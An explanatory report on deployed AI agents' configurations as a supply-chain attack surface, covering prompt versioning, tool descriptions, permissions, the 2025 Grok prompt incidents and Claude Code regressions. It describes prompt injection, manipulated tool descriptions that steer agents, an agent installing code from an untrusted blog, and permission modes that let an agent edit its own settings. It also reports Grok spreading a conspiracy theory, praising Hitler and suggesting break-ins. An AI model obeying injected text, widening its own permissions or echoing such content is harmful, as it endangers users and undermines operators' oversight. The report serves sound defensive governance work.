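# Prompts and agent permissions as a supply chain attack surface

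## What makes up a deployed agent's configuration?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what text should follow. On its own, it can only produce text. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools that let it take actions, such as looking up a record, moving money, or sending a message.

The company that deploys an agent, called the operator, is often not the company that trained the model. The operator writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that go before every conversation or task. It declares tool connections, which let the agent call programs or services, each with a description that the model reads. It sets permissions, the rules and credentials that decide which actions the agent may take and which need approval. It may also add skills, reusable packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads for a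 kind of task. All of these, together with the model version, make up the agent configuration. None of them is stored in the model's weights, so the operator, or anyone else who gains access, can change any of them in minutes without retraining anything. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, argue that even a perfectly aligned model needs limits because an agent's authority comes from the deployment. Both work for a firm that builds such controls, but their argument doesn't depend on its product.

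The running example is a shop's refund agent. It has a system prompt of about a page and three tools, which look up an order, issue a refund and email the customer. Software outside the model blocks any single refund above 100 dollars. At the start of each conversation, the shop's program fetches the current returns policy from a web page and adds its text to the model's input. The configuration names the model by an alias, such as "latest", which the vendor can point at a newer model.

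### From a request to an action

When a customer writes to request a refund for a cracked kettle, software assembles a prompt before the model receives her message. According to Anthropic's *Define tools* documentation for the Claude models, formatting instructions, tool definitions, the operator's system prompt and the tool configuration are joined, in that order, into one system prompt. Each tool definition contains a name, a plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema for its arguments. The model doesn't receive the tool's code, so it has to rely on the refund tool's description even if that description is wrong.

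The model then produces a structured request to look up order 5512. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own"; other code extracts the arguments, performs the operation and returns the result as more text. The program sends the whole conversation back to the model, which may request another tool. The loop ends when the model returns something other than a tool request, normally a finished answer.

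Permission settings apply after the model requests an action and before the action runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks each request against deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule. Operators can also add hooks, which are their own scripts that run before those rules, but the deny and ask rules still apply to a call that a hook has approved. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a gateway that sits between the agent and its tools. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a gateway with a policy attached blocks everything by default, and that a rule forbidding an action overrides one permitting it. Both products can also hide a forbidden tool from the model so that it isn't available to request.

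The $64 kettle refund passes because it is below the $100 limit. A $640 request would fail the same check, however convincing the customer's story.

### Where the parts live and how they change

| Part | Usual home | Who supplies it | What puts a change into production |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Source code, or a prompt-management service | Engineers, product staff | A code release, or moving a label |
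| Tool connection | A declaration in the operator's files; the description often sits on the supplier's server | Engineers pick the tool, its owner writes the description | A new declaration, or an edit by the supplier |
| Permission settings | Settings files, or a policy engine outside the agent | Engineers, users, security and compliance staff | Saving the rule |
| Skill | A folder, often copied from a public repository or marketplace | Staff or outside authors | Installing or updating the folder |
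| Model version | An identifier in the agent's definition | The model vendor | A new identifier, or the vendor moving an alias |

The prompt is the easiest part to change. A company that keeps it outside the source code can use a service such as Langfuse, which stores numbered versions and lets staff label them. Langfuse's *Prompt Version Control* explains that the application receives whichever version has the "production" label, so staff can deploy a new prompt or return to an old one by moving the label. Langfuse's *Prompt management at scale* presents this as a way for product managers to release prompts without a code release. *Roll out a prompt safely*, from another toolmaker, Pydantic, says such a change takes seconds. This speed helps when a company needs to withdraw a bad prompt, but it also means that one person's edit can reach every customer without going through a build or release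 process.

Anthropic's *Define your agent* describes an agent in the company's hosting service as "a reusable, versioned configuration". In its example of an update, adding the sentence "Always write tests" to a coding agent's prompt creates a new version number. A caller can also override the model, prompt, tools or skills for a single session without changing the stored agent, so someone who checks only the agent's version number would miss that a session ran on different instructions.

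Permission settings can be stored in several places at once. With Claude Code, a team can keep shared rules beside its source code, each developer can add personal ones, and a rule that a user adds mid-task takes effect at the next tool call. AWS stores the rules elsewhere, and its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) presents it as an advantage that security, compliance and operations teams can set tool rules without changing the agent's code. This separates writing the prompt from setting the limits, if the company assigns the two jobs to different people.

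Most tool connections follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). A program that offers tools through it is called an MCP server. The protocol's maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the MCP specification, a server responds to each listing request with the tools it currently offers, and that set may change. The shop's own files might hold only the server's address. If the owner of the email tool rewrites its description, the new text enters the refund agent's prompt the next time the program requests the list, or once a cached copy expires, without any change to the shop's files.

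The model alias works similarly. Google Cloud's *Model versions* states that an auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable model and switches automatically when a new one is released.

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public repositories that hold assembled setups for coding agents. The median setup had six components and about 7,000 tokens of text, which is several thousand words of instructions and more than most reviewers will reread for each small edit. The largest had 500 components. The search favoured repositories that advertise agent tooling, so an ordinary company's setup may be smaller.

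### Limits in words and limits in software

Suppose the refund prompt says to refund damaged goods once the customer has sent a photograph, and someone shortens this to "refund damaged goods on request". The shop starts paying claims it would have questioned the day before, even though no code has changed. This can happen because the model chooses the agent's next call based on all the text in its context, whereas an ordinary program's code fixes the conditions for a refund.

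That includes text the operator did not write. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions because it only predicts the next token. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text from an untrusted source, such as an email or a web page, acts as an instruction. The effects of changing a sentence are also harder to predict than those of changing a line of code, which a programmer can trace. A changed sentence makes some actions more likely and others less likely, by amounts nobody can determine from reading it.

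A spending limit in the prompt, such as "Never refund more than 100 dollars", will usually work, but a mistaken or manipulated model may still request a refund of 640 dollars. Anthropic explains in the Claude Code documentation that prompt instructions shape what the model tries to do, while only the permission rules change what the program allows. AWS goes further and advises its customers to treat the model as an untrusted actor. AWS has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells a gateway, but David C, who does not sell one, also recommends relying mainly on safeguards that contain no language model.

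Software limits can also fail, because software enforces the rule somebody wrote, which may not be the rule they meant. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement is that refunds be 500 dollars or less, but the rule permits only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly 500 would be refused. The shop's limit has a wider gap. It applies to each refund separately, so it would allow ten refunds of 90 dollars. Closing that gap requires a rule that takes earlier calls into account, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that keep a running total within a session. Claude Code's rules for shell commands match the text of a command, and Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program it names.

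How firmly a limit holds is also separate from who can change it, as the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code shows. The operating system enforces the sandbox, which confines shell commands to certain files whatever those commands do, but users can widen the sandbox's read access through their own settings. Claude Code itself enforces the permission rules, inside its own process, and users cannot undo a deny rule set by administrators. The shop's 100-dollar limit similarly takes the decision away from the model and gives it to whoever can edit the number.

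### The supply chain behind an agent

A software supply chain is everything and everyone that contributes to a running program, including source code, outside libraries, build tools, update services, and the people with access to any of these. An attacker who cannot break into a company directly may instead alter something the company will install itself. Kapner and colleagues treat the review of agent configurations as part of this chain. Oswal and Cadeddu explain that permission checks cannot replace such review, because the checks will still authorise and record an agent's actions after someone has replaced one of its components.

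Engineers have standard tools for noticing a replacement. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Version control software, such as Git, records successive states of a set of files and can restore any of them. Pinning means naming one exact version of a component, so that a later version does not replace it unnoticed.

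Pinning is the simplest of these to apply to the refund agent, since the shop could replace its model alias with an exact model identifier. It would then have to decide when to upgrade, and old versions are eventually retired. For whole agents, Snowflake's *Cortex Agent versioning* separates an editable live version from named snapshots that nobody can modify, and recommends making a snapshot before production use. Tools are harder to pin. Kapner and colleagues note that a declaration which names a tool package without a version can install different code on different days, and that even when the package is pinned, its dependencies can change unless a lockfile fixes them too. If the supplier runs the server, the shop has no package to pin, but it can store a hash of each tool description and compare it every time the tools are listed. This would detect changes to the wording, but not changes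 in behaviour that leave the wording the same.

Provenance is a verifiable record of where an artifact came from, who changed it and by what process. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, such as how it was built or reviewed. SLSA, a supply chain security framework, builds on attestations. Two-party review requires two trusted people to agree to a change before it takes effect.

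All of these require a list of parts. In *AgentFlow*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates such a list, called a bill of materials, from an agent's source code. They argue that the list must also record how the parts connect, including which agent can call which tool and what approval is required first. In their worked example, one agent searches the web and can hand over to a second, which can send email. Only one setting in the email tool's declaration prevents it from sending email without approval. An inventory could omit that setting and still look complete because it listed both agents and both tools.

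In *SoK*, a systematisation of earlier research, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) doubt that any list made in advance can be enough. They describe a traditional supply chain as static, with dependencies that developers declare and check before release, and an agent's as dynamic, because the agent picks up web pages, documents and tools while it works. Their example is a travel agent that searches for hotels in Berlin, reads a blog promising a corporate discount, then downloads and runs the code library the blog suggests. Nobody had vetted the blog or the library, because nobody knew the agent would find them.

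They divide this dynamic chain into two. The data supply chain is the information that the agent takes in. Manipulation there may last for one session and vanish when the session resets, or it may persist across sessions in a knowledge base or in the agent's long-term memory. The tool supply chain covers what the agent can do, and it has three phases:

- Discovery turns an intention into the identifier of a particular tool. An attacker can dress up a malicious tool's description so that the agent selects it.
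- Implementation turns the identifier into running code. The agent may have chosen the right tool and still load corrupted code, or a corrupted package that the tool depends on.
- Invocation runs the tool, which the paper writes as Invoke(T, θ, C) → (o, Δ). T is the tool, θ the arguments, C the context including credentials, o the output and Δ the side effects.

In the kettle refund, T is the refund tool, θ is the order number and the 64-dollar amount, C is the shop's payment credential, o is a confirmation, and Δ is the money leaving the account. The 100-dollar limit constrains θ, but it does not protect against a compromised T or a credential in C that could also pay suppliers.

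The paper also describes loops, in which one agent's output, including any planted instructions, becomes another's input. It somewhat overstates the contrast with traditional software, since many ordinary programs also pull in unpinned packages. A larger limitation is that it assumes an attacker who works only through the agent's surroundings and never touches the model weights, the system prompt or the hosting. The taxonomy fits the shop's returns page and outside tools well, but it doesn't cover an employee who rewrites the prompt.

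### Five sources of change

Staff can reconfigure an agent through carelessness, and default settings can contribute. In Anthropic's hosting service, the standard toolset uses the policy "always_allow" unless the operator sets another. If two people update the same field at once without stating which version they started from, the later edit overwrites the earlier one and neither person gets an error. For example, one colleague might restore the photograph rule to the refund prompt while another saves an older draft over it, and both would believe that their version is live. When the running configuration or behaviour departs from the approved one without hostile intent, the gap is called drift.

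A hostile insider can use the same screens to make harmful changes on purpose. Langfuse's protected labels stop ordinary members from changing which prompt is in production, but administrators and owners still can. An administrator who lifts the refund limit for an afternoon so that a friend can collect has a valid login but is tampering, which means making a deliberate change without proper authority. Outside intruders can also tamper, using a stolen password or key or a flaw in the software. If they act through an employee's account, the change log will show that employee's name.

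Outside suppliers can change the agent without touching the shop's systems, because the agent picks up changes to their products. This happens, for example, when the vendor points the model alias to a different model. Such changes are usually meant as improvements and at worst cause drift, but a dishonest or compromised supplier can tamper with the agent in the same way. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification warns in its safety principles that tools "represent arbitrary code execution", and it treats descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The operator has to decide which servers to trust, and may have checked a server only once, when installing it.

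The agent itself is the fifth source. Yang and colleagues note that agents routinely install packages during tasks and write to memories that shape their later sessions. An agent's permissions can also grow as it works. When a Claude Code user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves a rule that covers future sessions anywhere in that repository. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the agent can write to its own settings directory. Anthropic advises using that mode only in isolated environments.

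Change authority means all the people, accounts and programs that can alter an agent's configuration by any route. For the refund agent, it includes the product manager who moves the prompt label, the administrators of the prompt service, the engineers with access to the repository, the staff who own the refund limit, the owners of any outside tool servers and the model vendor. The web editor who maintains the returns page has no access to these parts but can still change which refunds the agent issues by editing that page.

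## What happened when Grok's instructions were changed?

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It has its own website and app, and an account on the social network X, where it reads people's posts and replies in public. Grok's behaviour changed abruptly three times in 2025, and each time xAI blamed the model's instructions rather than the model itself. Outsiders could confirm Grok's behaviour much more easily than its causes, and most of the evidence about the causes comes from xAI's own statements.

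### February 2025: one employee's line

xAI released its Grok 3 model in mid-February. The following weekend, users asked it who the biggest spreader of misinformation was, with a setting switched on that displays the model's reasoning. According to TechCrunch's report, *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025), the reasoning referred to an explicit instruction not to mention Donald Trump or Elon Musk. MacRumors (2025) reproduced a post of 23 February in which a user called Wyatt Walls gave the wording: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." The line belonged to the part of the prompt that dealt with search results, so it affected which evidence the model would use as well as whom it would name.

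Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and engineering lead, confirmed the change. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI pushed it, believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that Musk was not involved and that xAI reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out. According to AI News' *Grok 3 Briefly Censored Mentions of Trump and Musk, xAI Reverses Change*, TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour once, and Grok was naming Trump again by Sunday morning. xAI didn't say when the line was added, so outsiders can't tell how long it was live before users found it.

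Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X, "People can make changes to Grok's system prompt without review?" VentureBeat printed a reply from another user, Chet Long, who said that of course they could not and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. If Long was right, someone had approved the change and the company was blaming one employee for it. But neither man offered evidence about how xAI released prompts that month, and VentureBeat gives no sign that Long had inside knowledge.

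Babuschkin's account suggests that xAI didn't enforce any check on changes. An employee can push a change without asking anyone only if the release software doesn't require approval. xAI may have customarily reviewed changes, or even had a written rule requiring review, but one person's edit could still go live.

Babuschkin also said the episode showed that the system was working, because xAI keeps its prompts open. The Decoder (2025) noted that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this was a precaution against the text appearing in answers by accident. xAI had not yet begun publishing its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and users found the line because the model revealed it.

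### May 2025: an edit that bypassed review

According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The new text directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, into unrelated replies. It did this in response to a question about a baseball player's salary, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes, and to a picture of a dog.

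Users noticed first, since the replies were public. Aric Toler, a reporter at the *New York Times*, documented the pattern that day, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that CNBC and Gizmodo independently confirmed it. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that it lasted a few hours. Someone then deleted many of the replies, and Platformer reported that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before posting its explanation.

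xAI said that it already had a code review process for prompt changes and that the edit had circumvented it. It did not say who had done this or how. The Associated Press, in Newsday (2025), attributed the edit to an employee, which fits xAI's promise to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. Outsiders could confirm the replies and their end, but they had only the company's word for the time of the edit, the bypassed review and the absence of authorisation. The statement doesn't settle the February dispute either, because xAI could have introduced the review process in between.

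Grok's own replies aren't reliable evidence of what happened. Several included the claim that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real, but its reply was no when CNBC asked whether it had been programmed to promote the idea, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. After xAI's statement, it generated replies blaming a rogue employee. A language model generates such answers from the text it is given, which may include news reports about itself.

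On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect of the same edit, which reportedly instructed the model to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. If so, an instruction aimed at one subject affected answers about another, and some of its effect remained a day later.

xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that no employee could modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and catch what automated systems missed.

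### July 2025: old instructions return

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI edited Grok's prompt, which it was by then publishing. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quotes a new instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes another, to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's home. Outsiders suspected that the weekend edit was the cause.

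xAI blamed a different change. In a thread quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July it had updated code upstream of the bot, meaning code that runs earlier and feeds into it. The update unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions, old text that xAI no longer meant to use. Its engineers then ran ablations, experiments that take out one piece at a time to see whether the behaviour stops, and traced the trouble to three passages. One told the bot not to fear offending politically correct people. The others told it to reflect the tone and context of a post and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these led the bot to echo extremist posts in the thread it was answering when it should have refused.

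xAI did not say who wrote or approved the code update. On its account, though, anyone able to release that code could have caused the same accident, even without permission to edit a prompt.

In a letter to members of Congress that August, obtained by Jewish Insider, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and said that the company runs extensive evaluations before any update. It isn't clear whether those evaluations missed the problem or didn't cover this code, and her promise of additional pre-release testing fits either explanation. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues, 2025) had asked whether tests before the May and July updates showed signs of antisemitism and, if so, why xAI released the updates anyway.

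Lim also wrote that the fault was in the bot's integration layer on X, the code that connects the model to the social network, and that nobody had altered the model or its training data. In a 12 July post reproduced by Maginative (2025), however, Musk said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, the underlying model that xAI trains. The programmer Ian Bicking similarly objected that a small prompt change doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism.

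These accounts can be reconciled. The code update can explain why the behaviour began on 8 July, and the model's training can explain why a few lines about tone were enough to produce it. In that case, Lim's statement that the model was unchanged is true, but it doesn't rule out the model's training as a cause. Outsiders can't check the ablations, however, because xAI did not release the bot's complete input or the code that assembled it.

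### How the remedies held up

July was the first serious public test of the remedies xAI had promised in May, which included monitoring. xAI said that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, and that the update was live for 16 hours before it disabled the bot. The update went live at 11 PM on 7 July, so the bot ran until about 3 PM, at least three hours after xAI noticed the problem. It may also have been misbehaving for much of the night before. In its first public response, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI said it had acted "since being made aware of the content" and thanked X's users for helping it to spot problems quickly. xAI may well have had a monitoring team at work, but if so, the team was slow for a bot that posts in public, where each reply can spread before anyone deletes it.

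Stricter review is harder to judge, since xAI hasn't published a description of the new checks. Requiring a second person's approval might have stopped the February line, if the software enforced the requirement and that person objected. It would do less to stop a change ordered by the reviewers' boss. By xAI's account, the July failure bypassed prompt review because nobody edited the prompt. A programmer at the shop with the refund agent could bypass review the same way by changing the code that loads the agent's instructions so that it uses last year's draft, from before the shop required photographs. The current prompt's history would show no edit. To catch this, a reviewer has to see the text the model will receive after the code runs, along with some test conversations.

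The published prompts helped reporters quote the weekend edit within days and criticise a decision that xAI had made openly. But if xAI's explanation is right, they also drew attention to the wrong lines. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, first guessed that the published lines were at fault. After xAI's thread appeared, he found that the quoted sentence about politically correct people was nowhere in the repository's history. He described xAI's process for updating the repository as manual and urged the company to automate it, so that deploying a prompt would also publish it.

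### Why a published template isn't the running prompt

xAI's repository holds templates, as SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* explains. A template is a text with named gaps, and often with conditions that include or leave out whole passages. For each conversation, a program fills the gaps, decides the conditions and sends the result to the model. The gaps can hold a good deal. In a 2024 post collected in Willison, *13 posts tagged “xai”*, he relayed a security researcher's finding that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. Two people could therefore get different system prompts from one template.

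The shop has the same problem. If it published its refund prompt, readers would see a placeholder for the returns policy, but not the text that was on the web page the day a customer wrote in.

Even a complete template with harmless gaps doesn't show which template the program chose or what else it added. Model vendors can also add text. When Willison sent GPT-5 a request through OpenAI's programming interface without a system prompt, it returned the correct date, so OpenAI had evidently supplied it. A company that built a product on GPT-5 and published its entire prompt would still leave out the text OpenAI added. To prove what was running, xAI would have to record the assembled text for each request and let an outsider compare it with the published version. Those records would contain users' posts and personal details, so xAI could hardly publish them all.

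A change in behaviour may also have nothing to do with the prompt. The Decoder reported that in tests in April 2025 Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, even though xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected that xAI had adjusted the model by other means, but different search results or ordinary variation between answers could also explain the change. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about controls other than the prompt.

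### Has xAI kept publishing?

For some months, xAI published Grok's prompts. In July 2025, after users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own, xAI changed the prompts and published the edits, so Willison could quote them line by line. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies from that November, lists prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and several other uses. It found nothing comparable from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. However, the list has no entry for the personas whose prompts Grok's website exposed by accident. According to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*, one of those personas was meant to convince users of conspiracy theories.

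The updates stopped that same month. On 23 September 2026, xAI's GitHub page, where the company now uses the name SpaceXAI, still gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the prompt repository's last update. The company had updated three other repositories on 10 September. xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0* page lists new models released in the meantime, including Grok 4.6 in August 2026, and a product called Grok Bot, a team of agents that run continuously on their own computer. Grok's prompts very likely changed during that time. By then xAI had stopped keeping its promise to let the public review every change, at least for the chatbot and the bot on X.

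In a partial exception, xAI released the code of Grok Build, its coding agent, in July 2026, including the system prompts. xAI did this after users discovered that the program could upload whole folders of their files to the company's storage. Willison noted that the code arrived as a single Git commit, or recorded change, so readers could see the current prompts but no earlier versions.

Anthropic has maintained its archive for longer. ITPro reported that the company announced on 26 August 2024 that it would publish the system prompts of its Claude apps, and in April 2026 Willison called it the only major lab still doing this for its chat products. The archive gives dated versions for each model, so readers can compare them. Willison (2026) found in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 had gained a long section on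 copyright within days of news that music publishers were suing the company.

Willison also found that the archive can mislead readers about which rules a model still has. The older prompt told the model when it could end an abusive conversation, and the new one doesn't mention this. When Willison asked the model about it, the model described detailed rules for ending a conversation and attributed them to a separate block of text outside the published prompt. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, as Grok's replies in May showed, but Anthropic's documentation supports the general point that the archive is incomplete. Its *System prompts* page states that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. The archive also leaves out Claude Code and Cowork,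 two products in which Claude works as an agent.

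## How do approved changes alter behaviour nobody meant to change?

An operator can review every change and still end up with an agent that behaves in a way nobody approved. This drift takes three forms.

Configuration drift occurs when the running configuration stops matching the approved one, as when old instructions returned to Grok in July 2025. Comparing the two texts, for example by hash, would expose the mismatch.

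A side effect of an approved change is harder to find than an unapproved change, because the prompt in use is exactly what the operator approved. Suppose a shop adds "Keep replies short" to its refund agent's prompt, and the agent stops asking customers for a photograph. The edit was meant to shorten replies, but it also changed which refunds the shop pays.

Model drift occurs when the vendor points the model alias at a different model while the configuration stays fixed. Every file still matches, so the shop can detect the change only from the vendor's announcements or the agent's behaviour.

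### Three changes to Claude Code

The best-documented side effects come from Claude Code. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had become forgetful and less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes the company had made.

| Change | Dates live | Models affected | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
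| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster, cheaper resumption | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Shorter answers | Coding quality fell |

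Reasoning effort sets how long the model works on a problem before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and told users in a message inside the product. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic had misjudged how much the loss in capability would matter.

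The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. It also caches the conversation, storing a temporary copy that makes each new request cheaper and expires when a session sits idle. Anthropic meant to drop old reasoning once, after an hour's pause, because the cached copy would have expired by then. Instead, the program dropped reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. The repeated clearing also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

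This faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most command-line sessions, and finding the cause took staff more than a week. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the same code changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related repositories, while Opus 4.6 missed it. The bug involved the interaction of three systems, so a reviewer who read only the changed lines would probably have missed it too.

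The length limit was an edit to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line that capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final responses at 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing found no drop in performance, and Anthropic released the line together with Opus 4.7. During its investigation, Anthropic tested individual lines of the prompt on a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it in an older prompt might have found nothing. Releasing it alongside a new model also made it harder to tell what had caused a change in behaviour. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing companies' AI systems, ranks changing the model and prompt at the same time as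 the riskiest kind of change and advises testing each separately first.

The overlapping dates also made the causes harder to identify. Both the lower effort setting and the caching bug were live from 26 March until 7 April, when Anthropic restored the old default. It fixed the bug three days later and added the length limit six days after that. During the overlap, a user who had switched back to high effort would have noticed only the bug, and only after leaving a session idle, while a user who worked without breaks would have noticed only the lower effort. Together, the changes looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had begun investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

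This account relies mostly on Anthropic's word, although much of it is unflattering to the company. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes one outside check, in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Her finding fits the symptoms but doesn't identify their causes. InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that the length instructions stayed in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. If that is true, configuration drift followed the side effect, but one user's report isn't enough to confirm it.

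Anthropic then tightened its controls on prompt edits. It said it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and would keep testing the effect of each line. It built tools to make prompt edits easier to review and audit, and told its developers to confine a change meant for one model to that model. Changes that might reduce the agent's intelligence will also get a trial period and a gradual release, and more staff will use the exact version the public gets. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), an interview published in July, two team members said that a code owner must approve every edit to the system prompt. Willison asked whether they could be completely confident that a prompt edit improved the output, and Cat Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence".

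### How far small edits reach

Some short edits to a system prompt have large effects on behaviour. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models the same system prompts with one of three endings: no addition, a short paragraph urging caution, or a short paragraph urging the model to use its tools freely. Across 17,420 runs, they measured how often each model avoided tool calls that the rules forbade. Depending on the ending, that rate varied by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the most sensitive. Most of the test requests were for something forbidden, so the effect would probably be smaller with ordinary customers. Still, an operator could easily add a line encouraging tool use just to make an agent more helpful.

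Tool descriptions can matter as much as the prompt. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two tools that did the same job and edited only one tool's description. Over 516 test cases, adding one sentence that praised the tool made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it more than seven times as often as the other. The order of the list also had an effect. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. An engineer who sorted a tool list alphabetically could therefore change which of two similar tools an agent calls. The refund agent's three tools do different jobs, so it should be less sensitive to order.

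Other edits can change how an agent works with little effect on its results. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested different ways of giving two coding agents a file of instructions about a project. In 288 evaluated runs on 17 real tasks, the choice made no measurable difference to correctness. But on one project, whose file included a warning that its tests were costly, the agents ran the full set of tests less often. An operator who measured only success would have missed that change. The experiment could rule out only effects larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points, so it would not have detected a three-point drop in correctness.

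### A new model behind the same name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine model vendors disclose about changes after release. In the most striking case, DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine offer versioned names, but only two publish which versions their aliases currently point to. None lets outsiders confirm that the model answering them is the one in the vendor's safety evaluation.

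An approved change can reverse a finding about a model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a model play a troubled user in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT, starting from 14 prompts on subjects such as conspiracies and delusions. Two research assistants graded each reply for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back, and harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion. When the team retested the same model alias two months later, the balance between helpful and harmful behaviour had reversed. The graders agreed only moderately. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI had replaced the model or changed something around it.

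An upgrade can also improve a model overall while making it worse at a particular task. *ReCatcher* (2025) compared model versions on Python programming and found that GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at handling missing declarations and imports.

A prompt may also suit one model but not its successor. In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reported that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models, with no measurable loss. Older models kept the full prompt. Thariq Shihipar, the other team member in Willison's interview, said the old examples and prohibitions had over-constrained the model. The shop's prompt could likewise become a poor fit on the day its alias moves to a new model, even if nobody edits it.

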